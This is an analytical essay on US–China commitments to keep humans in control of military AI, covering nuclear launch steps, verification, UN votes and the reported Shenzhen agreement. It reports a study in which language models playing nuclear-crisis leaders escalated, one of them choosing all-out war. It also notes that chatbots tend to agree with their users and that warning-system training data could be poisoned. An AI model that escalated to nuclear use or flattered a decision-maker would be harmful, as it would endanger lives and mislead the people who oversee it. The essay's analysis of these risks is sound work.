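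The timing doesn't fit very well, though. At Woodside a year earlier, Biden had 14 months left in office and was running for re-election, and he got no limit. In May 2024, more than two months before Biden dropped out of the race, Paul Dean publicly asked China for a statement on the decision to use nuclear weapons. The deadline may have encouraged the Americans to settle for the shorter nuclear wording. It probably didn't stop a deal on drones, because there is little sign that the two governments were close to one.

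### Four decisions compared

We can use the earlier payoff table to compare nuclear launch with other military decisions. In it, a country does better to keep human control whenever *c*, the harm from accidents, exceeds *a*, the advantage of automating alone. The illustrative numbers below reuse the earlier values for nuclear launch and the earlier conventional case for the drone.

| Decision | Who decides now | Time to decide | *a* | *c* | Payoff if both automate | Better choice for each country |
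|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear launch | National leader | Minutes | 1 | 10 | −20 each | Keep the human |
| Starting a major operation | National leader | Usually days or more | 1 | 6 | −12 each | Keep the human |
| Approving a target list | Commander and staff | Usually hours | 4 | 3 | −6 each | Automate, narrowly |
| A drone's choice of target | Operator, or the drone itself | Seconds | 5 | 2 | −4 each | Automate |

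The US and China should find it nearly as easy to agree on human control over starting a major military operation as over nuclear launch. Governments plan invasions and bombing campaigns for weeks or months, so having a machine make the final decision in a second would save almost no time, while a mistaken attack could start a war between nuclear powers. But Beijing and Washington might disagree about whether a blockade, a cyberattack or an automatic counterattack counts as a major operation. A leader could also approve a plan in advance and leave software to decide when its conditions had been met.

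**Approving a target list** is the closest case. Software can produce targets much faster than people can check them. A staff approving 500 targets in a day, one at a time, has less than three minutes for each, and a rival that skips approval can strike sooner. But a mistake at this stage can be very serious, as when American forces nearly intercepted a Chinese vessel after a chatbot misidentified its cargo. In September 2026, critics told a hearing in Washington that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate (Oliverio 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

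With *a* at 4 and *c* at 3, a country gains only 1 by automating its target lists, whatever its rival does. If its leaders believed that *c* was 5, they would prefer to keep a human in the role. An agreement to share information about accidents could therefore have more effect on target lists than on drones, where *c* would have to more than double to change the decision, or on nuclear launch, where both sides should already want restraint.

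A promise about target lists would also hold if cheating took longer to detect. If the two countries repeat the choice every year on the same terms as before, one that cheats for two years gains 1.5 and later loses 3, so it ends up worse off. It comes out ahead only if it can hide the cheating for three years, when the gain of 1.75 exceeds the later loss of 1.5. With the drone, a cheater already comes out ahead if the rival takes two years to notice. But a target list may be harder to monitor than a drone, since nobody outside a headquarters can see whether an officer studied the list or just clicked "approve".

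**A drone's choice of target** should be the hardest decision to reach agreement on. It is the prisoner's dilemma from the earlier table, and jamming further increases the advantage of automating. Ukrainian intelligence says that in February 2025 Russia deployed a drone that can find and attack targets without any radio control. The United States is also investing, and plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating by October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

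It is also hard to say when a human has chosen the target. Just Security gives the example of a commander who sends a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. It isn't clear whether the drones may now search for them one by one, or whether that is a new choice that a person should make. If American lawyers can't settle this from their own directive, a joint rule with China would probably leave it open too.

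### What the record favours

The most useful clue is that the agreement did not include a promise to keep humans in control of decisions to start major operations. Leaders already make those decisions themselves, neither country has much to gain by automating them, and the promise would not have restricted any drones over the Taiwan Strait. If those were the only considerations, Biden and Xi could have added the promise in Lima.

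The simplest explanation is that the United States didn't ask for more. All of its known public requests to China concerned nuclear weapons, including the one Dean made when asked about the whole kill chain. The United States had already made its own nuclear pledge and could invite China to match it. It had no equivalent pledge for conventional war, because its own directive doesn't require a human in the loop, and it could hardly ask China to accept a stricter rule than it was willing to follow.

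One piece of evidence against this is that the South China Morning Post reported before Woodside that a pledge on autonomous weapons was coming. If its sources were right, somebody had raised the subject and one side or both had then dropped it, which would favour the explanations based on military advantage. But the same sources were wrong about a nuclear pledge at Woodside, so they may have been describing hopes more than a draft.

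The record best supports a combination of two explanations. Both leaders already wanted to keep the decision to launch nuclear weapons for themselves, and it was the one on which Washington had a promise ready that Beijing could copy. For drones, the main obstacle is probably the military advantage of autonomy, and definitions are a lesser one. The suspended talks and Biden's departure better explain why the text was so short and had no mechanism for carrying it out than why it covered only nuclear use.

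This only partly supports the competition argument. Its defenders are right that the Lima agreement covered a case where restraint was easy, and that drones are different. But nobody has shown that China refused to make a promise about major operations, so the lack of one can't be attributed to a Chinese refusal. The agreement Bessent described two years later reportedly covers decisions about such operations.

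## Whether the nuclear promise constrains anything

Sceptics argue that the Lima affirmation has no practical effect, because neither leader was going to let a computer launch nuclear weapons anyway. They add that it covers only one moment in a process that software can influence throughout, and that if either government broke it, the other would probably not find out. Defenders can reply that it keeps a person in a position to say no, and that legislators and other governments can build on it. The value of this safeguard depends on how much the rest of the process leaves that person to decide.

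### From warning to launch

Responding to a nuclear attack takes about seven steps. The table follows the American process because China publishes little about its own.

| Step | What happens | What software could do | Does the Lima sentence require a person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Detection | Satellites register the heat of a launch, and radars later pick up the missiles | Classify a flash as a missile or as something harmless | No |
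| 2. Assessment | Officers judge whether the attack is real, how big it is and where it is heading | Estimate the odds of an attack and predict its targets | No |
| 3. Conference | Commanders and advisers join the leader on a secure call | Summarise the intelligence, and so filter what the leader hears | No |
| 4. Options | An officer briefs the leader on possible responses | Draw up, rank and discard strikes | No |
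| **5. Decision** | The leader orders a strike or declines to | Recommend a choice | **Yes** |
| 6. Authentication | The leader proves his identity with a code, and a headquarters sends out the order | Check the code, then write and route the order | No |
| 7. Launch | Crews check the order and fire | Check the order and release the missiles | No |

Software could do everything in the third column, and both governments could still truthfully say that a human had decided. The fourth step is especially worrying because a leader with only a few minutes to decide will choose from the list in front of him. If a program ranks a dozen strikes but omits the option of waiting for more information, the leader still decides, but he may never consider the best choice.

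The second step has mattered most in practice. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly told his superiors that it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles. Petrov's job was to assess warnings, and he had no authority to launch. A government could therefore replace him with software today without breaching the Lima sentence, though doing so would breach the wider pledge that the United States, Britain and France made in 2022.

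AI already has some part in this work. Kimball quotes the commander of American nuclear forces as saying in March 2026 that AI and machine learning are "now integral" to the command's mission and help it interpret "vast data streams". That could mean missile warning or routine data such as maintenance records. Kimball worries that faster software will weaken human oversight of both a decision and the plans behind it, and the Lima sentence doesn't apply to plans.

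Nuclear warning is also an unusually hard job for AI. Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani of RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, point out in a January 2026 paper that there is little data for training such a system or checking its accuracy, because nuclear command is sensitive. The system might do well in simulations but badly in real use. An enemy could also tamper with the training data so that the system ignored a particular threat, and the operators might not notice until a crisis.

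### Eight minutes

A land-based missile takes half an hour to arrive, and the president has only the time left over from the other steps. A missile from a submarine close to the coast could arrive in 15 minutes or less.

Suppose that radars confirm an attack 12 minutes after launch, that assembling the conference and briefing the president takes another four minutes, and that missiles in silos can escape only if the order goes out at least six minutes before impact. With a 30-minute flight, the president has eight minutes to decide, from minute 16 to minute 24. With a 15-minute flight, he would have no time to decide even if the radars confirmed the attack after only five minutes, because the briefing would end at minute nine, when the order would have to go out. These durations are illustrative, and a president willing to rely on submarines can wait much longer, but they show why a commander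 might want software to speed up the early steps.

Faster software could help. If it cut the conference and briefing from four minutes to two, the president would have ten minutes instead of eight. But *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (Karim, 2026) reports that speakers at a forum before the nuclear ban treaty's review conference warned that AI in defence systems could leave leaders with less time to weigh their options and defuse a crisis. Both could happen, since software might save a government time on its own staff work while helping its rival attack faster.

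A leader needs those minutes to question the alarm. Suppose the chance of a real attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, and the warning software never misses an attack but gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. False alarms are then 100 times as common as attacks, so an alarm has about a 1% chance of being real. In a severe crisis, the chance of an attack on a given day might be one in 1,000. Attacks are then ten times as common as false alarms, and the same alarm has about a 91% chance of being real. The alarm looks the same on screen in both cases, so somebody has to judge how likely an attack was before it sounded.

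A second instrument helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. Suppose a radar would wrongly confirm a false satellite alarm only one time in 1,000. On the ordinary day, an alarm from both would have about a 91% chance of being real, up from 1% for a satellite alarm alone. But if a single AI system interprets the data from both, one flaw can produce both alarms. The second alarm then adds much less evidence, though the officers on the conference call would still see two confirmations.

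### How people treat a machine's advice

The Lima sentence matters most if the person deciding is willing to overrule the software. Some evidence suggests that people often aren't. Defense One (2026) describes research from the Wharton business school which found that people using language models, the technology behind chatbots, check the results less and less. They relied on the AI's judgement even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers called "cognitive surrender". A Princeton study found that chatbots tend to agree with their users, which gives users false confidence. That would be a bad feature in software advising a leader who already suspects an attack. Officers who have trained for one decision for years may behave differently from people doing ordinary tasks, but they would also be under far more pressure.

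*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a study from King's College London, offers some evidence of what advice the software might give. It tested three language models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. In each game, a pair of models played the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers in a crisis. Each pair of different models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

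On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Neither model could see the other's choice before making its own. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models received only descriptions of them, with no numbers to show which were more extreme. Occasionally the game replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one to simulate an accident, and told only that model about the replacement.

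Each model took a side 14 times. This is how often each reached a given level:

| Model | Nuclear signalling, such as alerts | Use of tactical (battlefield) weapons | Threat of strategic strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14 | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 9 | 5 | 2 |

GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times through the accident rule. It had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once, on the fourth turn. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

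The effect of deadlines is the result most relevant to a launch decision. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six appearances in games without a deadline and in all eight in games with one. Payne acknowledges that the deadline games also had different scenarios, so he can't fully separate the two effects.

These results fit some earlier ones. As Payne recounts, Rivera and colleagues found in 2024 that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. That same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with American national security experts in an imaginary crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario.

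Games like Payne's can't show how likely AI is to cause a nuclear war. The models played leaders, the one role the Lima sentence already denies them. They had nothing to lose, they may have treated the crisis as fiction, and the game had to have a winner. Each model made only 14 appearances, so one different outcome changes a percentage by about seven points. Newer models may also behave differently, and nuclear warning software is more likely to classify radar tracks than to debate strategy. Researchers have since begun to test models on a wider range of choices. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) covers proliferation and arms control as well as escalation.

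The games do show that a model can sound like a sensible strategist and still recommend nuclear use. GPT-5.2 described the nuclear campaign it had chosen as "controlled" and "strictly limited" to military targets, and the accident rule then turned it into all-out war. A leader might find such advice reassuring. The most important experiment would give experienced officers this kind of advice under time pressure and compare them with a control group that receives none.

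### The ship with the wrong cargo

The near miss with the Chinese ship in spring 2026 is a real case of people acting on a machine's assessment. CNN broke the story on 18 September. According to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a faulty intelligence report claiming that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme circulated in the American military during the war with Iran.

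The analyst responsible worked for Special Operations Command Pacific and had asked a chatbot about the ship's manifest, according to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026). The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that all of this comes from CNN's four anonymous sources, so the details could change.

The error entered at assessment, one of the seven steps, and almost reached launch. A chatbot's guess looks like any other finding once it is in an official document. Boarding the ship would not have broken any rule about who makes the final decision.

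A person caught the mistake, which supports the defenders of human control, but the planners had time to check again. A president with eight minutes could ask whether AI had produced a warning, but he would have to trust the answer. Requiring every assessment to state which parts came from AI would at least prompt him to ask, and it would do more to address this kind of error than the Lima sentence does.

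### Inspecting a promise about software

Missiles are relatively easy to count because silos and submarines are large, take years to build and show up in satellite photographs. Under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, each side could also inspect the other up to 18 times a year and could check how many warheads a particular missile carried.

None of this works for software. The difference between a program that recommends a launch and one that orders it can be a few lines of code, which technicians could remove before an inspection and restore afterwards. Governments also have a good reason to keep inspectors away, because anyone who studied the code might learn how to disable the system. RSIS notes that these systems are isolated and opaque by design.

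Inspectors would also have to catch smaller violations in command computers than in missiles. One hidden missile hardly matters when each side has hundreds, so missile inspections only need to reveal large-scale cheating. If ten of a country's 100 missiles carry extra warheads, inspectors who check ten missiles at random have about a 67% chance of finding at least one violation. If the country has altered one of its 100 command computers, ten random checks have a 10% chance of finding it, and one altered computer in the right place could be enough to start a war.

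Governments could still try several partial checks.

The UN General Assembly's 2025 resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* urges the nuclear powers to publish policies stating that AI systems in nuclear command "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. It also asks them to describe voluntarily how they put these policies into practice. These disclosures wouldn't reveal cheating, but a government that wrote down which steps need a person would find it harder to leave "human control" vague.

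A standard calculation can turn a program into a short string of characters, called a fingerprint, that changes if anyone alters even one line. Each country would give the other the fingerprint of its launch software but keep the program itself secret. Later, an inspector would choose a computer at random and repeat the calculation. A match would show that the software on that computer had not changed, but not that the original was harmless. Every legitimate update would also need a new fingerprint, and an inspector could never rule out a second computer elsewhere running different software.

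Designers could make launch depend on a physical key or switch with no network connection, so that no program could operate it. Inspectors would then look at wiring, which is easier to understand than code. This is probably the most convincing check, but it covers only the last step of a launch, and Kendall's objection about hidden switches applies to it. It also wouldn't stop a false warning from persuading someone to turn the key.

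One side could invite the other to watch a drill in which organisers feed a false alarm into the system and the crew has to catch it. Observers would learn how the procedure is supposed to work, but not whether crews follow it during routine duty.

The two governments could combine these, and they could report false alarms through the channel for AI incidents they agreed on in September 2026. The lack of inspection also does less damage here than it would with drones. If an automated launch system would harm the country that built it, as the payoff table suggests, neither side has much reason to cheat. Each only needs confidence that the other sees it the same way, and partial checks can provide some of that confidence.

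### American law and Trump's restatement

If no outside party can enforce the affirmation, domestic rules may matter more. Five weeks after Lima, Biden signed the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, in which Congress declared that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. The provision mentions the validation of messages from commanders and the principle that a person must act to carry out the president's nuclear orders. It therefore covers the sixth and seventh steps in the table, which the Lima sentence leaves open.

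But it is a statement of policy with no penalty, and it mostly covers what happens after the president has decided. It is also weak evidence that Lima achieved anything, since members of Congress had been proposing such limits since 2023. The Senate committee's draft of June 2026 goes further and would ban AI from deciding to launch. A later administration would find a statutory ban harder to drop than a sentence in a readout, because the president would need Congress to repeal it.

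The Trump administration has kept the substance of the promise. Its pledge at the Non-Proliferation Treaty's 2026 review conference covers more steps than the affirmation Biden and Xi made in Lima, but it restates the American pledge of 2022 and doesn't depend on the Lima affirmation. China's closest public equivalent seems to be the line in its 2025 white paper about keeping relevant weapons systems under human control, which doesn't specify which steps need a person.

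### How the nuclear powers voted

The 2025 UN General Assembly resolution took note of the Lima sentence and urged other governments to make "similar explicit declarations". This is the best evidence that the affirmation has had some effect beyond the US and China, though neither country voted for the resolution.

Mexico proposed the draft, and its delegate told the First Committee, which handles disarmament, that it created no new process and cost nothing (transcript in United Nations (2025), *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting*). The committee approved it by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. Argentina, Burundi, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against it (Bjertén and Varella (2025), in *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*). On 1 December 2025 the full General Assembly adopted it by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. China,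 India and Pakistan were among the abstainers.

RSIS summarises the reasons. Russia thought the nuclear-weapon states should discuss the subject among themselves before the Assembly did. The United States, Britain and France objected that the text did not reflect the potential benefits of AI for nuclear command. China's reasoning was similar, but it abstained.

Some countries without nuclear weapons shared the objection about benefits, so it was more than an excuse. In the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), Japan said it had abstained because of the need to balance risks and opportunities. Switzerland voted in favour but said the text could have better highlighted how AI might help to prevent nuclear war. Egypt, by contrast, regretted that Mexico had tried to win over the nuclear powers by giving up much of its original ambition, and that they "elected to turn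 their back" anyway.

Washington made a broader complaint about a separate resolution on military AI in general. It supported that resolution in 2024 but opposed it in 2025, warning of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" (quoted in Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). Klare sees the American votes against both resolutions as consistent with Trump's talk of a race for dominance in AI. That may be right, but the race can't be the whole explanation, because Britain and France also opposed the nuclear text.

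The General Assembly resolution went much further than the Lima affirmation, demanding human control and oversight of entire nuclear command, control and communications systems, which include all seven steps. The United States voted no even though its own pledge already covers most of those steps, so a vote against the text is poor evidence that a government plans to automate anything. For the same reason, China's abstention doesn't show that it would accept limits on warning or targeting. The votes do count against the idea that China is always the obstacle, since the United States was more opposed to this text than China was.

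The resolution isn't binding, but it put the subject on the provisional agenda for the Assembly's next session, which began in September 2026. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, describes the resolution as a cautious step limited by rivalry and uneven commitments. Countries without nuclear weapons have continued to press the issue outside the Assembly. On 4 December 2026, the 75 countries that have joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control, according to WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). All nine nuclear-armed states, including China and the United States, had boycotted the conference.

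## Whether the limit has since reached conventional operations

People who hold the weak version of the competition argument expect Washington and Beijing to agree about nuclear launch and little else, because in conventional war a country gains by removing humans from decisions. For two years after Lima, events largely fit that expectation. Then, on 20 November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi, meeting in Shenzhen the day before, had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. If Bessent described the meeting accurately, the two countries have extended the limit to conventional war, at least in words. But the Chinese account of the meeting records no such agreement.

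### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Shenzhen was the third Trump–Xi summit of 2026. At the first, in Beijing in May, the two men agreed in principle that their governments should talk about AI.

The two governments worked out the details during trade talks in September, before Xi's state visit to Washington. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchanges on AI as part of consultations on economic and trade issues. Bessent used those meetings to work on a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The trade setting probably explains why a treasury secretary announced an agreement about war two months later.

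After the visit each government published its own list of results. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both, the American one coming from the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026):

| Point | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
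| Subject | risks and benefits | risks and benefits |
| Next round | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | a bilateral communication channel | a bilateral communication channel |

The two texts differ only in the name and in whether the next round would take place "by" November or in November. Super intelligence, or SI, is the Trump administration's official term for AI, and Berkowitz reports that the White House said the two sides had agreed to use it. Beijing's text and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) both kept "AI". The difference in name is trivial, but it means that the White House had already announced one agreement with China that autumn which China's published texts do not confirm.

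Neither government explained what the incident channel was for. Berkowitz notes that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would have to tell the other. The channel might cover a drone that strays over a border, or it might cover only systems that have completely escaped their operators' control.

Also in September, the two sides agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report that calls the Chinese statement "light on details". Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the agency that the emphasis on working-level and military contacts looked like an attempt to make the calm between the two leaders last. Such a memorandum would help an officer ask the other side what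 its drones were doing, but it would not limit what the drones may do.

The November round of the AI dialogue seems to have started on time. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reports that by 11 November, eight days before the summit, Bessent had announced the launch. Neither the Chinese readout of Shenzhen nor the remarks Reuters quoted from Bessent's interview mentions a result. Officials may have worked out the understanding on military AI in that dialogue and left the presidents to endorse it, which would explain how it came up at a meeting devoted mostly to trade and Taiwan.

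### The accounts of Shenzhen compared

Three accounts of 19 November bear on the question. Bessent gave his on television the next day, and AsiaOne carried the Reuters report of it. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) gives the Chinese readout in English, and Yang and Wang's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump", 2026) gives it at greater length in Chinese. Vladimir Putin was also in Shenzhen, and the three presidents issued a joint text, which Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) prints in full.

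| Point | Bessent | Chinese readout | Three-power declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans in military decisions | Trump and Xi agreed | absent | absent |
| AI in general under human control | not in the quoted remarks | Xi urged it | absent |
| Nuclear war | not in the quoted remarks | absent | "cannot be won and must never be fought" |
| Next step | Trump and Xi meet in Miami in December | an action plan for relations | a dialogue on nuclear risks, with no date |
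| Form | television interview | one government's summary | joint text |

The Chinese text from Lima in November 2024 attributed the affirmation of human control over nuclear use to both presidents. In the Chinese readout from Shenzhen, Xi alone calls on the two countries to guard against AI's security risks and keep AI "always" under human control. That readout does record joint results elsewhere, including an agreement to draw up an action plan for what the two sides call a constructive relationship of strategic stability, so its drafters had an obvious place to put an agreement on military AI.

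In the readout, Trump is friendlier to AI than Xi is. He asks for more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". The Chinese version translates that last term literally (超级智能) but uses the ordinary word for AI when Xi speaks. Yang and Wang also name four of the Chinese officials who attended, all of them civilians.

Reuters quotes no American document in support of Bessent, although the White House issued a fact sheet on the trip the same day, *President Trump Brings Home Billions in Economic Growth and Strengthens America’s Security* (2026). As Reuters reported it, the agreement rests on one official's spoken account. Even the weaker clause from Lima, on "prudent and responsible" military AI, was better documented, since it appeared in an American readout.

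The declaration with Putin shows that the presidents could agree on a written text that day. Its four short points cover UN reform, fuel supplies, the International Criminal Court and nuclear war. Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026), in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, note that it contains no arms control commitments and quote Kimball of the Arms Control Association asking for "much more than rhetoric". The declaration doesn't repeat the Lima sentence either. Sullivan has said that Russia opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so the drafters may have left AI out to get Putin's signature, but they may equally never have considered including it. The promised dialogue on nuclear risks is more of a change, since China has long resisted formal nuclear talks. AI in early warning would be a natural subject for it.

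### How far to trust Bessent's account

Bessent was in a good position to know, because he had handled AI with the Chinese since at least September and spoke a day after the meeting. His phrase "major military operation" is too specific to be a loose paraphrase of Xi's general sentence about AI, which suggests that somebody had discussed military operations in particular.

The omission from the Chinese readout doesn't prove him wrong. Beijing also left the clause on military AI out of its Lima readout, but state television reported in October 2026 that the two presidents had confirmed it.

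There are reasons for doubt, however. Renshaw and Hunnicutt write that the trip produced "few tangible victories", and Bessent was presenting this agreement as one of its major achievements. Beijing's silence is also harder to explain than it was in 2024. In Washington in September, and again in Shenzhen, Xi had called for human control of AI, and China had already endorsed human control of relevant weapons systems in its 2025 white paper. An American president's agreement that the same principle applies to war would have been good publicity for Beijing, and a readout that mentions fentanyl and online fraud could have included it. Beijing might have stayed quiet to avoid a statement that others could quote against it in a war over Taiwan, but it accepts vaguer statements of that kind in its own documents.

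Both accounts may also be honest. Xi may have said that AI should stay under human control, Trump may have agreed, perhaps with a remark about war, and Bessent may have presented the exchange as a principle. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports Trump saying that the two men discussed super intelligence with great interest but did not go into a definition, which fits a loose conversation of this sort. BigGo is a news aggregator, though, and the "minimum guardrails" in its headline appear neither in the Chinese readout nor in Bessent's quoted remarks.

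The two presidents probably discussed human control of military AI and found that they agreed. The evidence that they settled on wording is much weaker. More than a week later, Udinmwen reported that neither side had yet explained how the agreement would work.

### Three sentences with different scopes

Bessent described the agreement three times in one interview, and its scope was different each time. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Later he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

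The differences show up when we apply each sentence to the same cases:

| Case | Any military decision | Major military actions | Launch of a major operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software starts an invasion on its own | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| A president orders a bombing campaign, and software then picks and strikes every target | Forbidden | Probably forbidden | Allowed |
| A drone in a campaign that a general ordered hunts soldiers by itself | Forbidden | Probably allowed | Allowed |
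| A ship's missile defence fires in automatic mode while the crew watches | Depends on "involved" | Probably allowed | Allowed |
| Officers order a boarding because a chatbot misread a cargo list | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The first sentence would be a large change because it would forbid the drone in the third row. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, permits that drone with senior approval, and China's 2022 paper accepts it as long as someone can call it off. Nothing suggests that either military is rewriting its rules to match the first sentence. Both of the other sentences include the word "major", so the narrower readings are more likely to be what Bessent meant.

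Even in the broad sentence, SI makes the decision and the human is only "involved". That word could mean that a person is informed, can stop the machine, must approve each action, or makes the decision with the machine's advice. The Lima sentence is stronger because it says humans keep "control" over the decision. Both governments could adopt "involved" without changing anything. China could read it as an operator's power to suspend a weapon, and the Pentagon could read it as whatever level of judgement it considers appropriate.

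"Major" is just as open to interpretation. A government could define it by the number of troops, the rank of the officer who gives the order, whether the target belongs to another state, or the possible consequences. In spring 2026, American forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship after a chatbot's error, a small operation that could have led to war. A definition based on consequences would cover the cases that matter most, but somebody has to predict the consequences beforehand, and the people who planned that boarding presumably didn't expect a war.

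### A thousand targets in a day

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 shows how little the narrowest sentence requires. Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that Maven, a targeting system built by the American company Palantir, helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of at least one about every 86 seconds.

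Trump's decision to go to war was enough to satisfy the rule that a human must be involved in launching a major operation. It would have been enough even if software had chosen all 1,000 targets and no officer had looked at any of them. By Anthropic's account, this isn't what happened. The system reportedly used the company's model Claude at the time, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that a human makes the final decision, though Bessent's last sentence would not require that.

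The 86 seconds is the average gap between strikes, not the time anyone had to examine a target. Planners had probably prepared many of the targets before the war, and several teams could have worked at once. Spending half an hour on each of 1,000 targets would take 500 hours of work, which 63 people on eight-hour shifts could do in a day. Requiring a second person to check each target would double the number of people to 126.

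This is a small staff for a military the size of America's, which suggests that the US could keep a human-control limit on target lists at this pace, as long as the strikes can wait half an hour. Many can't wait that long. A missile launcher that has just fired, for example, may drive away within minutes, and the competition argument still applies to targets like that. A rule could require a full review for buildings and a faster one for targets that move.

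A useful review requires more than time, though. One strike in the war hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Newsweek reports that press accounts citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, and that the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. If the intelligence was out of date, an officer who studied the same file for half an hour might have approved the strike too. A reviewer needs newer pictures or a reason to ask how old the file is, and keeping a human "involved" doesn't require either.

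Bessent's narrow sentence also doesn't cover wars that nobody decides to launch. If American and Chinese drones were patrolling near Taiwan, programmed to return fire, one could misread a manoeuvre and shoot. If each response came a minute after the last and used twice as many weapons, the tenth would use 1,024, ten minutes after the first shot. Officers on both sides would have approved only a patrol and a rule for self-defence, neither of which is a major operation. The Chinese specialists who warned that AI would make escalation harder to control were worried about something like this, and a rule about launching operations wouldn't address it.

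### Competing in the same week

Bessent said that rivalry with China would not affect the agreement. Both sides agreeing that a human must be involved before a major operation has "nothing to do with competition", he said. In the same interview, he called an American lead in AI the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said people were using for cyberattacks.

He was distinguishing between how good a country's AI is and what the country lets it do, which the competition argument usually conflates. The week's events fit that distinction. On 16 November, three days before the summit, the Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rule requires licences for certain exports to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, and limits how much computing power Chinese companies can use remotely in foreign data centres,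 according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026). Xi still went ahead with the meeting, and the mood was good. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes hand-holding and a brief hug.

A dispute over chips doesn't prevent the two leaders from talking about limits, but it is less clear whether those limits would have any value. A government that believes its rival is trying to hold back its technology has reason to suspect that any proposed limit serves the same purpose, and some Chinese commentators already suspected this in July. American officials may find a limit easier to accept while they think they are ahead than if their lead shrinks.

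At the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) specifies that Trump objected to global regulation. Trump's objection does not rule out an understanding between the two presidents about their own armed forces, but it makes a detailed one less likely, since definitions, inspections and a body to interpret them would closely resemble the regulation he rejected.

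### In larger forums

Both governments have been less accommodating in multilateral talks than with each other. In February 2026 Spain hosted the third international summit on responsible military AI, in A Coruña. Reuters reported that 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed 20 non-binding principles, including that humans remain responsible for weapons that use AI. Neither the United States nor China endorsed the principles. At the previous summit, in Seoul, the United States had signed and China had not, so it was the United States that changed its position.

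The United States showed the same shift in its 2025 votes at the United Nations and its hardening position in Geneva. The Geneva talks ended in the same month that Bessent announced his agreement, without a commitment to binding rules.

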